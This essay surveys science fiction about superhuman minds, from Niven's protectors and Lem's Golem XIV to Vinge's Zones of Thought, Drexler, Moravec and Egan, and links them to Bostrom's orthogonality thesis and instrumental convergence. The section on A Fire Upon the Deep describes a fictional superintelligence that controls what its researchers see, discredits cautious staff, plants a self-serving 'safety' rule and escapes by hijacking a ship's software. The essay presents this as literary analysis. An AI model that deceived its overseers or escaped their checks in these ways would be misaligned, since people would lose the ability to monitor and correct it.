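Brennan's plan for the war shows how far he will go. More Pak are coming, and they will wipe out humanity because they have no tie to it. Brennan enlists Roy Truesdale, his descendant and a former kidnap victim. After years of fighting Pak scouts in space, they head for Home, a human colony in another star system. Brennan intends to infect the colonists with the virus and turn them into an army.

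This must be an army of childless protectors, as Wikipedia's *Protector (novel)* describes it. A protector with living children would fight for those children. The horrible implication is that the plan has no place for the colonists' families if the colonists are to fight for humanity in general.

Truesdale kills Brennan before they arrive, but he has already caught the virus and changes into a protector. He then takes over the colony by trickery and force and carries out Brennan's plan.

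Truesdale considers the same plan before and after the virus changes him, and reverses his verdict. This is the closest the novel comes to an experiment. He may now be intelligent enough to see that Brennan was right, or he may simply want different things, and no amount of intelligence would have persuaded the old Truesdale. We can't tell which, because the virus changes intelligence and motives together, and no character gets one change without the other. The new Truesdale's opinion doesn't settle the question, since he would approve of the plan in both cases.

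I think the change of motive matters more. Before he changed, Truesdale could follow the case for the plan well enough, but he killed to prevent it. To support it, he would have needed a reason to stop caring about the colonists, and a better grasp of military strategy wouldn't have given him one.

### Thirty trillion people

*The Ringworld Engineers* (1979) contains a much stranger case. The Ringworld, later the model for Banks's Orbitals, is an artificial hoop around a star. Its diameter is about that of Earth's orbit, and people live on its inner surface. Readers had pointed out that a rigid hoop doesn't orbit its star, so any small push would make it drift until it hit the star. Niven therefore added engines along the rim to hold it in place. In the novel, most of these engines are missing, and the Ringworld is due to hit its sun within a year or two.

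Teela Brown, a human who has become a protector, knows how to prevent this. Some of the engines are back in position, but they are too weak. She could make the sun flare and direct the hot gas to the engines as extra fuel. This would push the Ringworld back into place, but the radiation would kill everyone near the engines, about 5 per cent of the population.

The Ringworld has about 30 trillion inhabitants, so the flare would kill 1.5 trillion and save 28.5 trillion, or nineteen for each one killed. This ratio understates the case for acting, because without the flare the ring would hit the sun and everyone would die, including those 1.5 trillion. The flare would shorten their lives only by the time left before the collision. If that is a year each, and the survivors would live another forty years on average, Teela would be sacrificing 1.5 trillion years of life to save 1,140 trillion.

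She can't do it, because she has come to regard the Ringworld's people as hers to protect, and her instinct prevents her from killing them or letting anyone else kill them. So she picks a fight with her old companion Louis Wu and his party, and fights badly enough for them to kill her. They are then free to light the flare.

Teela's instinct works more like a ban on harming anyone under her protection, and no number of other lives can outweigh it. If she had only needed to compare the number of lives, this decision would have been easy. The ban is stricter than most human moral codes, since plenty of people who would refuse to kill one person to save nineteen would be less sure about refusing if that person was certain to die within the year anyway.

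Evolution might well produce such an instinct. A Pak protector looked after a family or a clan, and would hardly ever have gained by killing some of its descendants to save the rest. A blunt rule against such killing would also be safer than a calculation, which could go wrong or which a clever enemy could manipulate. But the rule could fail badly when somebody applies it to trillions of strangers.

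The case also complicates what Niven had said about free will. Phssthpok has to take the best action once he sees it, but Teela's instinct prevents her from doing so. Her predicament resembles that of Speedy, stuck between an order and a danger. Unlike Speedy, she understands what is wrong with her and is clever enough to arrange for someone without the instinct to finish the job. She evidently wants the 28.5 trillion to live, since she goes to great trouble to lose a fight.

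This is hard to reconcile with *Protector*, in which Truesdale ends ordinary human life for an entire colony to create his army, because the rest of humanity is at stake. Teela can't weigh lives this way. Perhaps the adopted goal takes a different form in different people, but it is more likely that Niven needed a ruthless protector for one plot and a helpless one for the other. Either way, the goal "protect your own" doesn't determine what a protector should do when the only way to save most of its charges is to kill some of them.

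### How far the philosophers' terms fit

The protectors look like a perfect illustration of the orthogonality thesis. Their intelligence rises enormously, and they use all of it to protect their descendants. One of Bostrom's arguments for the thesis could almost describe them. He says that an agent, however intelligent, could have standing desires strong enough to override everything else, and a protector has exactly one such desire. His argument holds even if beliefs alone can move someone to act without a desire, which some philosophers, following David Hume, deny.

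But the protectors are a rather tame example, since Bostrom remarks that it wouldn't be very surprising if an intelligent alien wanted to protect its offspring, because evolution tends to produce such motives. His more striking claim is that artificial minds need not care about offspring, food or survival for their own sake. Someone could accept everything in *Protector* and still deny that a superhuman mind could devote itself to making paperclips. In any case, a novel can't establish Bostrom's thesis and can only make one combination of mind and goal easier to imagine.

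Bostrom pairs the thesis with a claim he calls instrumental convergence, which holds that minds with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those are useful for almost anything. Staying alive is one example, since an agent that places no value on its own life still has a reason to survive if it has work to do.

This describes protectors well. A protector values its own survival only as long as it has someone to protect. It is very hard to kill while it has descendants, but stops eating if it has none. Brennan also spends his two centuries acquiring knowledge, technology and secret influence, which he would have wanted for nearly any large project.

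The fit is worse for goal preservation. Bostrom's reasoning about why agents guard their final goals implies that a human who loves his friends, his freedom and his work should refuse the root, because the protector he becomes will not care about any of them in the same way. Niven deals with this by making the root's smell irresistible, so the breeder eats it without considering whether the change serves its existing values.

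Phssthpok's adoption of the species as his cause is even harder to explain. If he valued his life only as a means of protecting his family, then once they were gone he had no reason to stay alive and look for a new purpose, so something else must have made him search. Evolution could account for it, since a childless protector who served the species would be helping distant relatives. But in that case the protectors' evolved goal was never quite as simple as "protect your bloodline", and part of it can be redirected. A designer who wanted to use a protector safely would need to know what goal it might adopt next.

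### The computer that lost interest

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem took nearly the opposite view in *Golem XIV*. He published its first parts in 1973, the same year as *Protector*, and the complete book in 1981. The Golems are American military computers built to plan strategy, each more intelligent than the last. The fourteenth announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrines or in America's place in the world. The army can't change the machine's mind, even with threats, and eventually lets it go to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures on humanity and on itself.

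The lecture on humanity could be a reply to Niven, although there is no sign that Lem intended it as one. Golem tells its listeners that organisms are the means by which the genetic code is passed on, that evolution doesn't exist for their benefit, and that intelligence appeared because it helped pass on the code. But an intelligent being can discover this purpose and refuse to serve it. Golem considers this ability to refuse the most promising thing about humans, and Niven's protectors lack it.

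The orthogonality thesis allows for a mind that prefers philosophy to war, so Golem does not by itself show that the thesis is false. The generals may have failed to give the machine the goal they had in mind. They built something that could plan a war and assumed that it would want to. This is an easy mistake to make, because promising young officers are usually both able and loyal.

Lem seems to have had a stronger idea, that minds above a certain level tend to outgrow the purposes they were built for. Golem isn't the only machine in the programme to lose interest in strategy. If every such mind outgrew its purpose, that would contradict Bostrom. But Lem gives little reason to believe this beyond Golem's own eloquence, and Golem isn't neutral, because a mind that cared only about philosophy would naturally think that other great minds come to care about it too.

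Niven and Lem also present their superhumans differently. Niven shows what Brennan does and says little about his deeper thoughts. Lem has Golem talk for most of the book and explain that it has to simplify itself to be understood. Lem's method is much riskier, because every paragraph has to sound like the work of a greater mind. It would also suit a protector poorly, because a protector's goal would leave it very little to lecture about.

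### What Vinge took from Niven

No known document shows that *Protector* influenced the later theorists. Bostrom discusses a protective alien in a single sentence, without mentioning Niven, and credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with the pioneering papers on convergent goals. Readers have noticed a resemblance. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a post to an online discussion group, says that Campbell's rejection letter to Vinge has "cousins" in Niven's writings on superintelligent beings. This is a well-read fan's comparison and gives no evidence of who had read whose work.

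In his 1993 essay, Vinge discusses intelligence amplification and worries that millions of years of evolution have made humans see competition as deadly. He suggests that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one with a core "based on fang and talon". Brennan would have been a good example of this concern, but Vinge doesn't mention the protectors.

The essay does cite Niven, but for a different story, "The Ethics of Madness" (*Worlds of Science Fiction*, April 1967). Vinge argues that a mind that never grows can't really live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. He calls Niven's story the most chilling picture of this he has seen.

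The story has no superhuman mind. Douglas Hooker's body chemistry will make him paranoid unless a medical machine treats him regularly. A warning bulb burns out, so he doesn't know the drugs are running low, and he goes mad and kills four people. After he is cured, his former friend Greg Loeffler chases him out of the galaxy. Hooker's ship can feed him and keep him physically young and sane more or less indefinitely.

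By about the year 120,000 he hasn't had an original thought in centuries. He follows a fixed schedule from the kitchen to the gym to the steam room, and spends two hours a day looking at the rear-view screen. One day he wonders whether he damaged Loeffler's ship when he fired a laser at it long ago. He forgets the question, then remembers it two days later. He takes a month and a half to realise that if he turned his own ship sideways, Loeffler's would turn too and he could see its side. While he waits for it to turn, he misses his time in the steam room, and he shivers and sneezes until that hour is over.

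He then sees that the other ship's living quarters melted away ages ago. Loeffler has been dead nearly all this time, and an autopilot has kept up the pursuit. Niven writes that Loeffler might have given up, but the autopilot "never would, never could". Hooker turns off the screen and goes down to the steam room.

This understandably stayed with Vinge. Hooker has everything that people usually want from immortality, but his mind wears down into its own habits. In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, Vinge said his dream in life was to be a whole lot smarter and live forever, but that ten thousand years in a mind of human capacity would be like playing a tape loop. He thought that humans don't have enough depth to use so much time. On this view, greater intelligence would make a very long life worth having.

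Phssthpok also spends ages alone in a ship, but his mind doesn't decay into routine, perhaps because he has a destination. He doesn't grow either, though, and few people would choose to live as he does. Vinge could easily have read Niven's story about Hooker when it was new, because the same issue of the magazine contains "The Accomplice", one of Vinge's own early stories.

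## Vinge's stories: keeping the superhuman out of sight, 1966 to 1992

For a quarter of a century, Vernor Vinge looked for ways to write about superhuman minds without writing out their thoughts. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in *Strange Horizons* (2003) that readers of hard science fiction can often spot the device an author has introduced to keep the background intelligible. Either superhuman minds haven't arrived yet, or something forcibly keeps them out of the story. Vinge used a different device in nearly every story of his own, and each device limits what readers can learn about such minds.

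### A chimpanzee with a range of fifteen miles

In "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), the mathematician William Dunbar links a chimpanzee's brain to a distant computer, and wants the two to work together as closely as the parts of a single brain. Dunbar's team has to connect the computer to the government's central files to program it, and nobody cuts the connection afterwards. The chimpanzee, Norman, absorbs everything in the files, almost a million billion bits, in about six weeks.

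Norman reasons like a superhuman only once. While hiding on a rooftop in Michigan, he connects many small facts about Soviet politics and suddenly knows that the one bumbling Soviet spy on record must be cover for a larger operation. He can't explain why, but he is right. Otherwise he takes his plans from adventure stories, and they fail. When he tries to play the double agent, for example, the real spy keeps hold of his arm.

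Vinge also makes Norman unable to think coherently more than about fifteen miles from the computer, because signals take too long to pass between them. He runs too far, his thoughts break down into missile coordinates and strings of digits, and soldiers pick him up. The limit is convenient but implausible. Light covers fifteen miles in about eighty millionths of a second, while nerve signals take several thousandths of a second to cross a human brain, so the delay would hardly affect a real brain.

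General Pederson, who runs the base, knows he caught Norman mostly by luck. He tells Dunbar that nobody can outthink something that is by definition smarter, and that one unstable person with this invention could kill or domesticate the human race. He intends to have the project banned. Then he learns that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer, and that one of their leaders means to be next. He decides he has to go ahead, because a probable disaster is better than a certain one. He never considers bargaining, though a government that was losing a civil war would have been a poor prospect for it. The story ends just before anyone amplifies a human.

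### The Mailman's slow replies

*True Names* (1981) briefly puts the reader inside an enlarged human mind. Its hackers call themselves warlocks and experience the world's computer network as a landscape of magic. Federal agents discover the real name of one of them, Roger Pollack, and force him to hunt a mysterious newcomer called the Mailman. Pollack and his ally Erythrina take over more and more of the network's computing power to fight the Mailman.

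Vinge describes the result mainly as a flood of perception. In a passage that SciFi Mind quotes, the two of them hear ten million telephone conversations at once and take in "data that was not information and information that was not knowledge". Norman had the same trouble with his files. Once the pair learn to cope, they can manipulate almost any institution in the world, but they give up the power after they win. Their senses and reach are vastly greater, but they still have recognisable human worries, so Vinge never has to invent a thought that Pollack couldn't later remember and explain.

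The Mailman never talks to anyone live. He sends written messages and answers after long delays, which the warlocks take for extreme caution. Erythrina eventually works out that he is a program left over from an abandoned government security project and has been growing in the network ever since. He can plot the takeover of a country and pass for a person in writing, but he is too slow to pass for one in live conversation.

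So the Mailman is slow but not stupid, which is almost the reverse of weak superhumanity. Anyone who could think for a day before each reply would seem cleverer than they are, and so would a slow program. The program also has an alarming advantage over a slow person, because its owner could speed it up by moving it to a faster computer, without any new discovery about intelligence.

The idea for the story, in which a program pretends to be a person, came from a joke Vinge once made. He told Wired that in 1978 or 1979 he was using his university's computer from home when a stranger started typing messages to him. They chatted for a while, each trying to find out who the other was, until Vinge said he was really a personality simulator and said goodbye.

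### Missing the end of humanity

In *The Peace War* (1984), a catastrophe and a government hold technology back. The government enforces its ban with "bobbles", spheres inside which time stops. In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, Vinge said the singularity is in this novel too, "but far offstage". He regarded a big enough disaster as one of the obvious ways round his problem, since it leaves a mixture of old and new technology that an author can describe.

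In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people use the same spheres to travel into the future. A person inside one can skip a century or a million years without ageing. A few hundred people are in bobbles when everyone else disappears at some point in the twenty-third century, and they come out to an empty planet. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* compares this Earth to an abandoned playground. The survivors then travel tens of millions of years further, gathering stragglers and hoping to restart civilisation.

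They disagree about what happened. One thinks aliens exterminated humanity, another that people destroyed themselves, and a third that Christ returned. Tunç Blumenthal, who left later than the others, remembers people linking their minds ever more closely to machines and to one another. He thinks they became something greater and moved on. But he missed the event, and he describes himself as a fairly ordinary worker who didn't understand what the most advanced groups of his own time were doing.

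The travellers' equipment supports Tunç's account to some extent. Those who left just a few decades later than others brought far better machines, and The Alexandrian, a review of Vinge's whole career, observes that an individual in this novel can be an entire economy. Readers can see that progress was accelerating, even though no character was there at its peak. But such powerful machines would also have made it easier for people to wipe themselves out.

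SF Encyclopedia and Brown (2017), in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, both accept that humanity evolved and departed. Vinge clearly leans that way too, but he could hardly have confirmed it, because proof would have required some record of what people turned into, and he believed that neither he nor his detective could have understood one. This device has a serious drawback. Since the superhuman minds leave nothing behind, readers can't learn from the novel what they wanted or why they didn't come back for the people in the bobbles.

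Vinge connected the singularity with Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers find no sign of other civilisations. He told Blaschke that the silence of the sky is in space what the singularity is in time, and he told Wired that he increasingly suspected other civilisations had become too strange to interact with. In *Marooned in Realtime*, Earth has gone silent in the same way.

### A galaxy with a ceiling on thought

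Vinge still wanted to write about interstellar empires with people in them, but this seemed impossible by his own argument. A civilisation advancing fast enough to build starships would probably build or become something superhuman first, so the empires would belong to minds he couldn't portray. A disaster that delayed those minds would also delay the starships. Stasis could carry his characters past the singularity, but they would then be alone. He needed a universe where intelligence stopped increasing while most technology could keep improving.

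Vinge told *Lightspeed* that *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) rests on a "magical assumption" that superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain parts of the galaxy. A brilliant machine carried into one of them would stop being brilliant, so ordinary people can live there without anything cleverer taking over.

Such a refuge with ordinary physics would make a poor setting for an empire, because ships would need years or centuries to travel between stars. Vinge therefore added a region further out where ships can travel faster than light but minds still can't rise far above the human level. Superhuman minds, called Powers, live beyond that. At the galaxy's centre, even human thought fails. The complete scheme, which he called the Zones of Thought, looks like this:

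| Zone | Location | What is possible | Kind of story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | The galactic core | Animal intelligence at best | Almost none |
| Slow Zone | Further out, including Earth | Human intelligence, travel below the speed of light | Long voyages between isolated worlds |
| Beyond | The outer stars and space above and below the disc | Faster-than-light travel, machines of roughly human intelligence | Space opera |
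| Transcend | The outermost fringe and the dark between galaxies | Superhuman intelligence | The singularity |

The limit on intelligence varies within the Beyond. Links between minds and computers work badly in its middle and much better near the top, where some inhabitants are on the verge of becoming superhuman. That may be why SF Encyclopedia places superhuman machines in the Beyond, although Vinge's own description rules them out.

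Vinge said that without the Zones he could have had this variety only by moving forward through time as technology improved. In the novel, all the stages exist at once, and characters can fly from one to another. The singularity becomes a place that a civilisation can move to or avoid. Many move because the side with better computers wins almost any war or commercial contest, and the best computers work only near the top. Civilisations that stay lower down are weaker but remain recognisably themselves.

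The Alexandrian calls the Zones a cheat, but an unusually honest one. Many authors leave superhuman machines out of their futures without comment, whereas Vinge made the restriction a law of nature and built the plot on it. He doesn't explain how such a law could work. If Egan is right about computation, a Zone might make brilliant thought extremely slow, but it's hard to see how a Zone could prevent it.

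Clute (2020), in *Introduction*, traces the Zones to the damping field in Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave*. Vinge named Anderson among the writers who shaped his ideas, though he wasn't discussing *Brain Wave* in particular. Anderson used the damping only to start his story, but Vinge made it a permanent part of his setting's geography.

The characters don't know why the Zones exist. They have theories, including that superhuman minds arranged them, but *A Finite Future* (2011) notes that these are only guesses. The librarian Ravna Bergsndot considers the Zones a natural protection and suspects that minds like hers would not exist without them. Vinge created the Zones because he needed somewhere for characters like her to live.

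### Opening the archive

The novel begins with human researchers from Straumli Realm, a rich, ambitious society, who have found an archive on an airless world just inside the Transcend. The archive has been out of contact for perhaps five billion years. The researchers see it as an old library that might make their people wealthy. To be careful, they use their own computers, work far from home and plan to spend years on the project.

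The archive holds "recipes", instructions for building better machines, but it isn't alive and at first contains nothing that can act. The researchers follow the recipes one at a time, and each stage seems to be under control. Within about a year, their local network has passed the human level, and they have barely noticed. Copies of two of the researchers, Sjana and Arne, are running inside it and realise that a Power is about to be born, which other characters will call the Blight.

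Sjana and Arne suspect the same thing. The humans put their children into cold sleep and load them onto a container ship, while secretly preparing an armed frigate. The Blight knows about this and finds it amusing. Shortly before it is ready to spread, it checks the lab's oldest databases and finds that somebody loaded a data container onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier. It abandons its schedule, kills everyone left on the ground and shines a communications laser at the fleeing frigate until it gets into the ship's software through a sensor. The frigate explodes before the Blight can stop its jump. The Blight hardly notices the container ship getting away, which is its great mistake, because a weapon against it is on board.

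Vinge assumes that such a mind could grow and act extremely fast. In the *Prolog* (1992), five or ten seconds bring more change than ten thousand years of human civilisation. That is at least thirty billion times our pace, compared with a million times for the prisoner in Vinge's later essay. But the Blight has existed before and is rebuilding itself from its own plans, so the scene doesn't show how fast a new mind could improve. Physical limits still slow it down. At the end it can only watch the frigate from nearly a light-second away, and it needs minutes and hours to build transmitters and ships.

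Vinge treats deception more carefully in the novel. In Chapter 8, Pham Nuwen, a spacefarer from the Slow Zone, asks how the researchers failed so badly if they kept their distance and could stop as soon as anything departed from the records. An alien trader explains that caution is enough in the lower Beyond, but that the recipes can't be properly examined there because they don't run. In the Transcend they do run, and become sentient, so testing one means creating a sentient being.

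Ravna then guesses how the researchers lost control. The new devices leak onto the lab's network and change the information that people see. The most cautious staff start to look incompetent. False threats appear, and the emergency seems to require more powerful devices with fewer safeguards. Everyone can follow the rules conscientiously and still make the wrong decision, because the evidence comes through machines that the Blight controls. Even the rule that kept supply ships away was part of the trap. The archive had suggested it as a safety precaution, and it left the researchers with nobody outside to consult.

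This argument doesn't show that testing is always useless. The researchers used the machine's own network to check whether the machine was safe, and people who kept independent records might have done better. Sjana and Arne try something similar by talking in an airless tunnel with their helmets touching, but they are too late, and even the dust at their feet may be reporting on them.

The Blight wants to survive and to regain the dominion it once had, and five billion years of defeat have not changed these goals. Vinge doesn't explain why it wants to rule, and he calls its mood "simple hunger" once it seems to have no enemies left. This fixed drive helps his plot in the same way that a protector's instinct helped Niven's.

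Vinge's working notes show that he disliked writing the scene from the Blight's point of view. "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV -- too bad!" he complained. He had advised other writers to keep their supermen offstage, but in this scene one narrates an escape attempt. As a compromise, he presented its feelings as an approximate translation. The narrator proposes to "try emotions", then offers elation, horror and frustration, and warns that what the Blight felt was both more and less than a human would feel.

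Vinge also had to explain how humans could fool the Blight, and his answer is that they had help. When the Blight examines itself after the explosion, it finds blind spots that somebody installed long before the humans arrived. Its old enemy evidently knew how to hide things from it. This is a fair solution because it attributes the Blight's mistake to a comparable mind, but it also lets Vinge make the Blight as careless as the plot requires.

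### Fish and fishermen

The Blight is unusual among the novel's superhuman minds. Ravna considers the Powers malevolent, playful or indifferent, and says almost all of them have better things to do than exterminate cockroaches. When Pham wants to understand them, she asks how long a fish would have to study to understand human motives. She reminds him that people keep animals, torture them, rescue them and wipe them out, and says the Powers have a million variations on each.

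Intelligence doesn't give these minds a shared morality or purpose, and most of them don't share a purpose hostile to us either. This is close to what the orthogonality thesis predicts. It isn't very comforting, because one Power that preys on lesser minds can do enormous harm while the others are busy with something else. Under the Blight, for example, officials in Straumli Realm start to behave as if someone else were controlling them.

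Since the Powers can't work effectively lower down, Vinge needed a go-between. A Power called Old One rebuilds Pham from the remains of a dead spacefarer and uses him to look around and speak. Pham is sometimes himself and sometimes a mouthpiece, and he can't always tell which. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge recalls that this gave him a direct witness to the nature of the Powers. Pham can report what contact with a Power feels like without having to think like one, much as Stapledon's journalist describes John.

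Vinge added Pham late in writing the book. He had already drafted a large part of Ravna's story with a different companion, in a version where Straumli Realm was a warlike empire that released the Blight in a desperate effort to avoid losing a war. He dropped that version because he thought it was too weak. Its plot resembled Pederson's dilemma, with people turning to a superhuman mind because they feared an enemy. In the published version, nobody is threatening the researchers, and they open the archive because it might make them rich.

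The weapon on the container ship eventually works by moving the Zones. A huge region of the upper Beyond becomes part of the Slow Zone, and the Blight dies because it can't function there. So do many of its innocent neighbours, whose civilisations depended on the same technology. EBSCO's summary describes a substantial piece of high civilisation as set back for some time, while Tropedia's *Zones of Thought*, a fan-written page, puts the deaths in the trillions. The fan page is probably nearer the truth, because people's lives depended on machines that suddenly stopped.

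Niven's Teela Brown had faced a similar choice and couldn't make herself kill some of her people to save the rest. Pham uses the weapon to do it, and the victims have no say. Vinge invented the rule to protect ordinary minds from superhuman ones, but Pham's use of it as a weapon kills a great many ordinary minds.

### Ideas in the air

Vinge told Blaschke that the idea of the singularity "arises very naturally", and that people who thought about technical progress in the late twentieth century ran into it "for the most part independently". He claimed to have added only the name at the 1982 conference.

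Vinge told Reason that he had grown up immersed in stories by Stapledon, Anderson and Campbell, many of which put superintelligence in the far future. The statistician I. J. Good had described almost exactly the same idea as Vinge's in a 1965 paper on "ultraintelligent" machines, but Vinge said he probably didn't find that paper until the 1990s. He began planning his first story in 1962, before Good's paper appeared, which supports his account for that story at least.

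Yet in notes from 2001, which Barnes & Noble reproduces, Vinge credited Good, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider with helping to put these ideas "into the air" in the 1960s. He had come to see his early outlook as simply a product of their thinking. Their influence may show in "Bookworm, Run!", where Dunbar defends his project as "human-computer symbiosis", a phrase close to the title of Licklider's well-known 1960 paper, "Man-Computer Symbiosis".

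These statements are compatible if people can pick up ideas without reading the papers that first contained them. A teenager who read every science magazine he could find might absorb Licklider's phrase without hearing Licklider's name. But then "independently" is a little too strong. Vinge and Good could have reached the same conclusion separately while drawing on the same discussions of computers, so it is risky to infer from a close resemblance that one had read the other.

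## Nanotechnology, uploading and endless life enter the picture, 1983 to 1997

Niven's protectors become both brilliant and almost ageless by eating a root, simply because Niven decided that the root would do both. Later writers, in the 1980s and 1990s, found a reason for great intelligence and endless life to arrive together. A superhuman mind designs nanotechnology, which in this fiction means molecule-sized machines that can build or rebuild almost anything. These machines repair or replace people's bodies, so nobody has to die of old age. People then live long enough to change almost completely, and it becomes hard to say whether the person who began such a life still exists centuries later.

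Different people contributed the parts of this now familiar future, and several of the best-known stories leave one out or put them in another order. Two nonfiction writers supplied most of the engineering ideas.

### Drexler's repair machines

In May 1985 the engineer K. Eric Drexler spoke at a life extension festival at Lake Tahoe. Drexler (1985), in *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, told the audience that he had asked what future technology would make possible. One answer, which he hadn't set out to find, was a way for people to live indefinitely in perfect health.

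Drexler (1985) points out in *Cell Repair Machines II* that a cell's working parts move around inside it, so molecular machinery can travel there. Biologists can also push a needle into a cell and operate crudely on its chromosomes, and the cell sometimes survives. A repair machine could therefore reach the damage, identify the faulty structure, take it apart and rebuild it. Drexler thinks these abilities, directed by a computer, are all that is needed to repair a cell.

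The computer's task is the hardest part of this plan. It would have to find the damage among billions of molecules, recognize a healthy cell and keep the patient alive in the meantime. The comparison with living cells makes the individual movements believable but gives little reason to think a human programmer could direct them all, a problem that a novelist can solve by giving the work to a superhuman mind.

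In the foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky wrote that stacking atoms at will might give people better spacecraft and let them reverse the effects of age and make their bodies faster or stronger. Drexler's central machine is the assembler, which would push atoms or molecules together to bond them, whereas ordinary chemistry mixes ingredients in a solution. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* records, Drexler warned that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Novelists have mostly ignored this warning and paid more attention to "gray goo", which Frauenfelder's short summary of the book describes as a blob that turns everything it touches into more of itself.

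Drexler also included a chapter on thinking machines, in the same part of the book as his chapters on healing and long life. He argued that assemblers could build brain-like computers that ran about a million times faster than brains, and that fast artificial engineers could then design better assemblers. Either technology could therefore lead to the other, and the standard story starts with the superhuman mind. By 2026, molecular engineering had advanced considerably, mostly through chemistry and biology, but nobody had built the tiny rigid machines Drexler described.

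### Moravec's surgeon

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed to leave the body behind. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, describes how Moravec extended the steady doubling of transistors on a chip into a forecast of superintelligence early in the twenty-first century. His book *Mind Children* (1988) also contains the best-known procedure for uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer, where it continues to run. It goes like this:

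1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, and rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain.
2. The instruments scan a thin layer of tissue, recording its chemistry and the signals passing through it.
3. The surgeon writes a program that simulates the layer, gives it the same inputs as the living tissue, and adjusts it until the outputs match.
4. The patient presses a button. While the button is down, electrodes override the living neurons and send the simulation's signals to the rest of the brain. The patient can switch back and forth until satisfied that nothing feels different.
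5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue, which no longer does anything.
6. The hand moves down to the next layer and starts again. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand and the old body dies. The patient wakes in a new mechanical one.

The button makes the procedure feel safe, but it can't show whether some part of the patient's experience has gone. If the simulation sends the same signals as the tissue did, the patient will say that nothing has changed in either case. Moravec answered that a person is a pattern and that the material carrying it doesn't matter, since bodies replace much of their material anyway.

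But a pattern can exist twice. If the surgeon scanned every layer and removed none, there would be two people, one in the skull and one in the computer, and both would remember lying down for the operation. Moravec accepted that copies were possible. Destroying the tissue during the scan removes the person who could dispute the claim of the one in the computer, but it doesn't make the one in the computer any more genuine.

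### Clever cells and rival factions

Greg Bear combined tiny machines with superhuman intelligence in "Blood Music", which appeared in *Analog* in June 1983 and became a novel in 1985. Vergil Ulam, a researcher at a biotechnology company, engineers some of his own white blood cells to learn. When his employers order him to destroy them, he injects them into himself to smuggle them out. The cells improve his eyesight and mend his back, then work out that there is a world outside him.

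In the novel, the cells spread across North America and dissolve most of its people into living tissue, but preserve their minds, which go on thinking inside it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Transcendence* describes this as an apparent global disaster that turns out to be transcendence, with a climax that pays homage to Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End*. Bear left a few people unabsorbed, and he used one of them, a slow-witted young woman named Suzy McKenzie, to show readers an emptied New York. Anderson had used a farmhand in a similar way in *Brain Wave*.

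Bear reverses the first step of the standard story, because no great mind designs the cells. Ulam makes them with little idea of what they will do, and the superhuman intelligence emerges as they work together. His motives hardly matter after the first injection, so the safety of the whole species depends on what one resentful employee does with a syringe.

In Bruce Sterling's *Schismatrix* (1985), humanity gradually divides into new species without a superhuman designer. People throughout the solar system have split into two camps. The Shapers use genetic engineering and psychological training, while the Mechanists rely on software and artificial body parts. New species emerge as each side adopts whatever helps it survive against the other. Some people seal themselves permanently inside spacesuits, and one woman grows until her flesh forms the walls of a habitat.

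Sterling's hero, Abelard Lindsay, lives through about two centuries of this, changing his name, his allies and much of his body. Exile, debt and political danger force most of his decisions, and he never faces a single choice about whether to stop being human. Drastic change in the novel comes from competition between ordinary people, which is a believable cause and one we have more experience of than superhuman minds. Readers who expect one such mind to bring about the future may still find the plot shapeless.

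### A woman who kept saying yes

In Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" (1989), a woman who works with trees near Mount Rainier meets a man who works with computers. He tells her about the singularity, which she finds unattractive but later accepts piece by piece. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, lists headbands, nanobots, rejuvenation and immortality among the steps. Each new technology worries her until she tries it, after which "it just didn't seem to matter."

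Stiegler spreads Moravec's operation over a whole life. Each small change leaves his heroine enough like herself to judge the next one, but by the end she is something her younger self would have refused to become. Bostrom's argument about goal preservation suggests that people should turn down a change that would replace what they care about, but it is much harder to apply when no single step replaces very much.

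Her approval after each step is weak evidence that the step was good for her, since the treatment may have altered her judgment as well as her body. Truesdale also approved of Brennan's plan once the virus had changed him. But unlike Truesdale, she had time to stop and think between changes, and Stiegler stresses this difference. The people who come through his singularity safely are, like her, cautious without being frightened, and many bolder people destroy themselves.

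### Copies that edit themselves

Greg Egan doubts that minds of a greater kind than ours are possible, and his novel *Permutation City* (1994) depicts uploading without them. Ordinary companies scan people's brains and sell them a continued existence as software. Computing power is expensive, a shortage that a superhuman designer would presumably have solved. These Copies therefore run many times slower than living people, and a rich Copy has better prospects than a poor one.

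A Copy can also change its own personality. One called Peer has set a program to give him a new, randomly chosen passion from time to time. During one of these phases he carves more than a hundred thousand table legs and is completely happy. Niven's Douglas Hooker gradually fell into a routine without noticing, whereas Peer chooses his and removes the part of himself that would have objected. This prevents boredom, but that may not be a solution if boredom helps people notice that they are wasting their lives.

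In *Diaspora* (1997), set mostly after 2975, millions of software citizens live in communities called polises and think hundreds of times faster than people with bodies. When a burst of radiation from space threatens life on Earth, two citizens, Yatima and Inoshiro, bring nanomachines that can scan a human body and turn the person into software, but many of the people they try to save refuse to be uploaded.

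The citizens can preserve their goals by running programs called outlooks, which monitor a mind and keep its chosen values in place. Someone who loves mathematics can use one to make sure they still love it in ten thousand years. But Inoshiro, after watching people die on Earth, adopts an outlook that makes their deaths seem unimportant. Yatima is appalled, and Inoshiro no longer feels any regret that Yatima could appeal to. An outlook protects bad values as well as good ones, and its owner can no longer tell which kind it is protecting.

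### Room 108

Roger Williams combined all these elements in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* and gave the superhuman mind orders that it could never discard. Williams, a programmer in New Orleans, outlined the story in 1982, wrote it in 1994 and published it online in 2002.

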